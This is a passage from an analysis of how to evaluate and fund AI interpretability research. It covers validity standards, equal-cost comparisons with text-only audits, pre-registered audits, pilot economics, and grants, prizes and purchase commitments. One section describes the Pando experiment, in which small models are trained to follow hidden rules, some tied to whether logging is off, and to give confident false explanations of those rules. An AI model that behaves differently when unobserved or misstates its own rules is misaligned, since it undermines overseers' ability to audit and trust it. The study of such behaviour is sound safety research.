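| Attribution faithfulness | Do the components that a method ranks as important really affect the behaviour? | Correlation between the method's scores and the effects of changing the components |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour does the explanation cover? | Share of inputs on which changing the components matters |
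| Stability | Does the finding survive changes that shouldn't affect it? | Agreement across random seeds and reworded prompts |
| Causal validity | Are the components necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour? | Performance after switching off the components, or everything else |
| Human interpretability | Does the explanation help people? | Accuracy of people's predictions with the explanation, minus their accuracy without it |

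Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly. It answers 30% correctly with a proposed circuit switched off, and 72% with only the circuit left on. The circuit's necessity score is 1 − 30/90 = 0.67 and its sufficiency score is 72/90 = 0.80. Researchers should compare these with the scores for random sets of components of the same size, because removing enough of any network will damage it.

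Barez and colleagues acknowledge that the pass marks are somewhat arbitrary and that testing all five dimensions is expensive. A bigger limitation for funders is that none of the dimensions measures safety, so a complete and stable explanation of how a model finds rhymes could do well on all five. The standards are most useful for rejecting wrong explanations before anyone pays to apply those explanations.

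Researchers should set the pass marks before they see the results. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), a study of small language models, credits three of its most useful findings to this practice. When a claim fell short of its pass mark, the failure was plain, and nobody could quietly replace the claim with a weaker one.

Lan and colleagues go further and propose a public platform where researchers would post replications, criticisms and negative results, and gradually turn them into guidelines. They cite GRADE, a system for rating the certainty of medical evidence, as a precedent. They also warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour. Support for stricter standards is somewhat narrower than the number of papers suggests, because Fazl Barez co-wrote the survey and all three 2026 papers (Lan et al., Orgad et al. and Lee et al.).

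An explanation of a model has failed if people or AI agents who have it predict the model's behaviour on new inputs no better than those who don't.

### Does it beat the best alternative at the same cost?

Orgad and colleagues describe comparing interpretability methods only with each other as "grading on a curve." Even when researchers include ordinary methods in the comparison, they can credit an interpretability tool for information they could have gotten by simply asking the model.

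In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) designed a test to separate the two. They trained 720 small models to follow hidden yes-or-no rules, which could depend on whether logging was switched off, for example. Some models learned to explain their rule correctly, some learned to give a confident false explanation, and some learned no explanation. AI agents then had to predict a model's answers to new questions. They all saw the same ten questions and answers, and most also received either an explanation drawn from the model or the output of a tool that examines its internals.

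When the models gave honest explanations, asking for one worked at least as well as using any internal tool. When explanations were missing or false, tools that measure how sensitive the answer is to each part of the input raised accuracy by 3–5 percentage points, while SAEs and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. If the test had included only honest models and never asked them for explanations, an unnecessary tool could have looked valuable.

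A comparison at equal cost should count computing and staff time. Suppose a team with an internal tool finds 12 of 20 faults for $50,000, and a team that uses only text finds 10 for $5,000. A fair comparison would give the text-only team another $45,000. If that team then finds 13 faults, the tool has failed. The tool has also failed if its advantage disappears on a new model or on faults that were not planted for the test.

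### Real flaws and changed decisions

Finding an unplanted flaw is stronger evidence than finding a planted one, because researchers can't tailor their tool to a flaw they don't know about. The finding can still mislead if the flaw is harmless, if the researchers don't report their unsuccessful searches, or if someone could have found the flaw by reading the model's text carefully. To reduce these risks, a funder can require teams to register every audit in advance and give a team that sees only the model's text the same budget to search first. The team with the internal tool should also show that the flaw affects what the model does.

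A run of audits that find nothing new is informative only if it is long enough. If a tool finds a serious flaw that other methods missed in one audit out of ten, there is a 12% chance that it will find none in 20 audits and a 4% chance that it will find none in 30. Thirty audits without such a finding are therefore good evidence that the tool's rate is below one in ten. The models may have had few such flaws to find, so auditors should also plant some to check that the tool works.

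A changed decision is even stronger evidence of a good return. Orgad and colleagues count something as an action only if people would not have taken it without the interpretability result. This is hard to establish afterwards, because a company can credit its interpretability team with a delay that it would have ordered anyway. The company could record whether it planned to release the model, retrain it or add safeguards before it saw the interpretability results. An outside auditor could then check how often the results changed the plan. If the results reveal serious faults and the plan never changes, the research is producing no safety return for that company.

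Even a changed decision may not reduce harm. A company that withholds a model never learns what the model would have done, and the warning may have been a false alarm. The historical record is almost no help in judging whether a programme prevents catastrophes. Suppose a programme that works cuts the chance of a catastrophe from 1% a year to 0.5%. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is then 95% if the programme works and 90% if it doesn't. Someone who initially gave the programme a 50% chance of working should raise that to only 51% after ten such years.

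Common harms are easier to measure. A company could add a monitor to a random half of its low-risk sessions, then have people check samples from both halves for harm. It couldn't reasonably run the same experiment with the most dangerous misuse, so funders will have to judge work to prevent it by test results, near misses and changed decisions.

### Basic research whose benefits come late

Much basic research would do badly on these tests for years. Orgad and colleagues report David Bau's argument that curiosity should guide some research because nobody yet knows which techniques will prove useful. They agree that exploratory work is necessary, and give two examples of it proving useful. In 2021, researchers proposed that some layers of a language model work like a memory that looks up stored information, and by 2022 others had built on the idea to edit facts in models. Research on induction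 circuits in 2021 and 2022 influenced the design of Mamba, a 2024 alternative to the usual kind of language model.

Both ideas found a use within about three years, which suggests that funders don't have to wait decades for any sign of success. But Orgad and colleagues say such successes are a small part of the literature. Mamba was also an advance in building AI, so its return is scientific and commercial, with no obvious safety benefit.

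A funder can judge basic research earlier by asking whether its claims are right. In the first two years, independent teams should be able to reproduce the main result, and it should predict something that the original team hadn't seen. Perhaps five years after the grant, someone outside that team should have used the result in a method that passes a practical test. If the replications fail, the funder can stop funding the work early. If they succeed but nobody has found a use by the later date, the research may still be good science, but it should compete for a science budget instead of a safety budget.

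### A small pilot before full funding

Funders can avoid much of the cost of bad programmes by paying for a pilot first. Consider a hypothetical programme that costs 100 and has a 20% chance of success, which would be worth 600. Funding it in full has an expected net value of 0.2 × 600 − 100 = 20.

Suppose a pilot costing an extra 10 passes 80% of good programmes and 20% of bad ones. Of 100 such programmes, 20 are good and 80 are bad, so 16 of each pass. The funder spends 1,000 on pilots and 3,200 on the 32 programmes that pass, and gains 9,600 from the 16 that succeed. The net value is 5,400, or 54 per programme. The funder loses four good programmes but avoids paying for 64 bad ones.

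The gain depends on a quick pilot and a good test. In the next table, each year of delay cuts the remaining value of success by 20%, because dangerous systems may arrive before the research is ready.

| Good programmes that pass | Bad programmes that pass | Delay | Expected net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pilot | No pilot | None | 20 |
| 80% | 20% | None | 54 |
| 80% | 20% | 1 year | 35 |
| 80% | 20% | 2 years | 19 |
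| 70% | 30% | None | 36 |
| 70% | 30% | 1 year | 19 |
| 60% | 40% | None | 18 |

A two-year delay removes the pilot's whole gain over funding everything at once. So does a one-year delay combined with a slightly worse test, or a test that passes 60% of good programmes and 40% of bad ones. A test can also get worse over time as researchers learn what it rewards. If bad programmes come to pass 63% of the time while good ones still pass 80%, the pilot is no better than funding everything at once. This is a strong reason to keep some test cases secret and to replace them regularly.

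Basic research needs a different pilot. Requiring practical results within a year might pass only 30% of good basic programmes. If it also passed 20% of bad ones, the expected net value would fall to 4, much lower than with no pilot. Replicating an early result would be a more suitable test, though this may be impossible when a project produces nothing until it is complete.

### Milestones, prizes and promises to buy

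Grants, prizes and the advance purchase commitments that the Federation of American Scientists proposed reward different results, so the choice among them depends on what the funder wants to learn or buy.

| Instrument | Rewards well | Rewards badly | Who pays for failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milestone grant | Replications, recorded predictions, fair comparisons | Discoveries that nobody can specify in advance | The funder, up to the last milestone paid |
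| Prize | Unplanted flaws, proof that a popular method fails | Slow work that needs money at the start | The competing teams |
| Advance purchase commitment | Reliable tools that people will use | Basic research | The developer and its investors |

A *milestone grant* pays a team in instalments as it reaches agreed results. If the team is paid only when its tool beats a baseline, it has a reason to choose an easy test or a weak baseline. A funder can instead pay for a properly conducted comparison, even if the result is negative, and make funding for further development depend on the tool's success.

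A prize lets a funder reward a result without choosing a team or a method. It suits goals that are hard to reach but easy to check, such as finding a serious flaw in a released model that a text-only audit missed. The rules would have to define "serious", or entrants would submit harmless oddities. Prizes can also duplicate effort. If four teams each spend $2 million for an equal chance at a $10 million prize, together they spend $8 million on one result. Small university groups may be unable to risk that much, and only teams with access to a company's model can compete to find flaws inside it.

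With an *advance purchase commitment*, a funder promises to buy a product that doesn't exist yet if it meets a set standard. For example, a government might promise to buy 100 model audits at $50,000 each from any developer whose tool finds at least 20% more real faults than a text-only audit of the same price. The $5 million would pay for a working service, and the audits could influence real decisions. But if the standard were poor, the government would end up with 100 useless audits, and the promise would add little if AI companies were already prepared to buy the tool.

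None of these instruments can pay researchers directly for averting a catastrophe. A prize or purchase commitment also can't replace ordinary grants for early research, because researchers need salaries long before they have anything to submit or sell. A sensible combination would be grants with review dates for basic work, milestone grants for tests of existing methods, and purchase commitments once a tool has passed those tests. Prizes are best reserved for the few results that outsiders can verify easily.

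### Observations that should change funding

A funder can write down in advance which results would change its budget. Each result below applies mainly to the method or programme that produced it. For example, a failure of SAEs would be a poor reason to cut spending on probes.

| Reason to raise funding | Reason to lower funding |
|---|---|
| A tool finds a serious unplanted flaw after a text-only team with the same budget has failed | Thirty registered audits find no such flaw |
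| Explanations improve predictions on new inputs beyond what the transcript and the model's own account allow | Explanations add nothing, even when the model's own account is missing or false |
| Independent teams reproduce a finding with new seeds and prompts | A partly random version of the method scores equally well |
| Internal evidence changes a release or training plan that a company had already recorded | Companies keep their plans even when the evidence reveals serious faults |
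| Someone outside the original group turns a basic result into a method that beats the best baseline | Replications fail, or the review date passes without any practical use |
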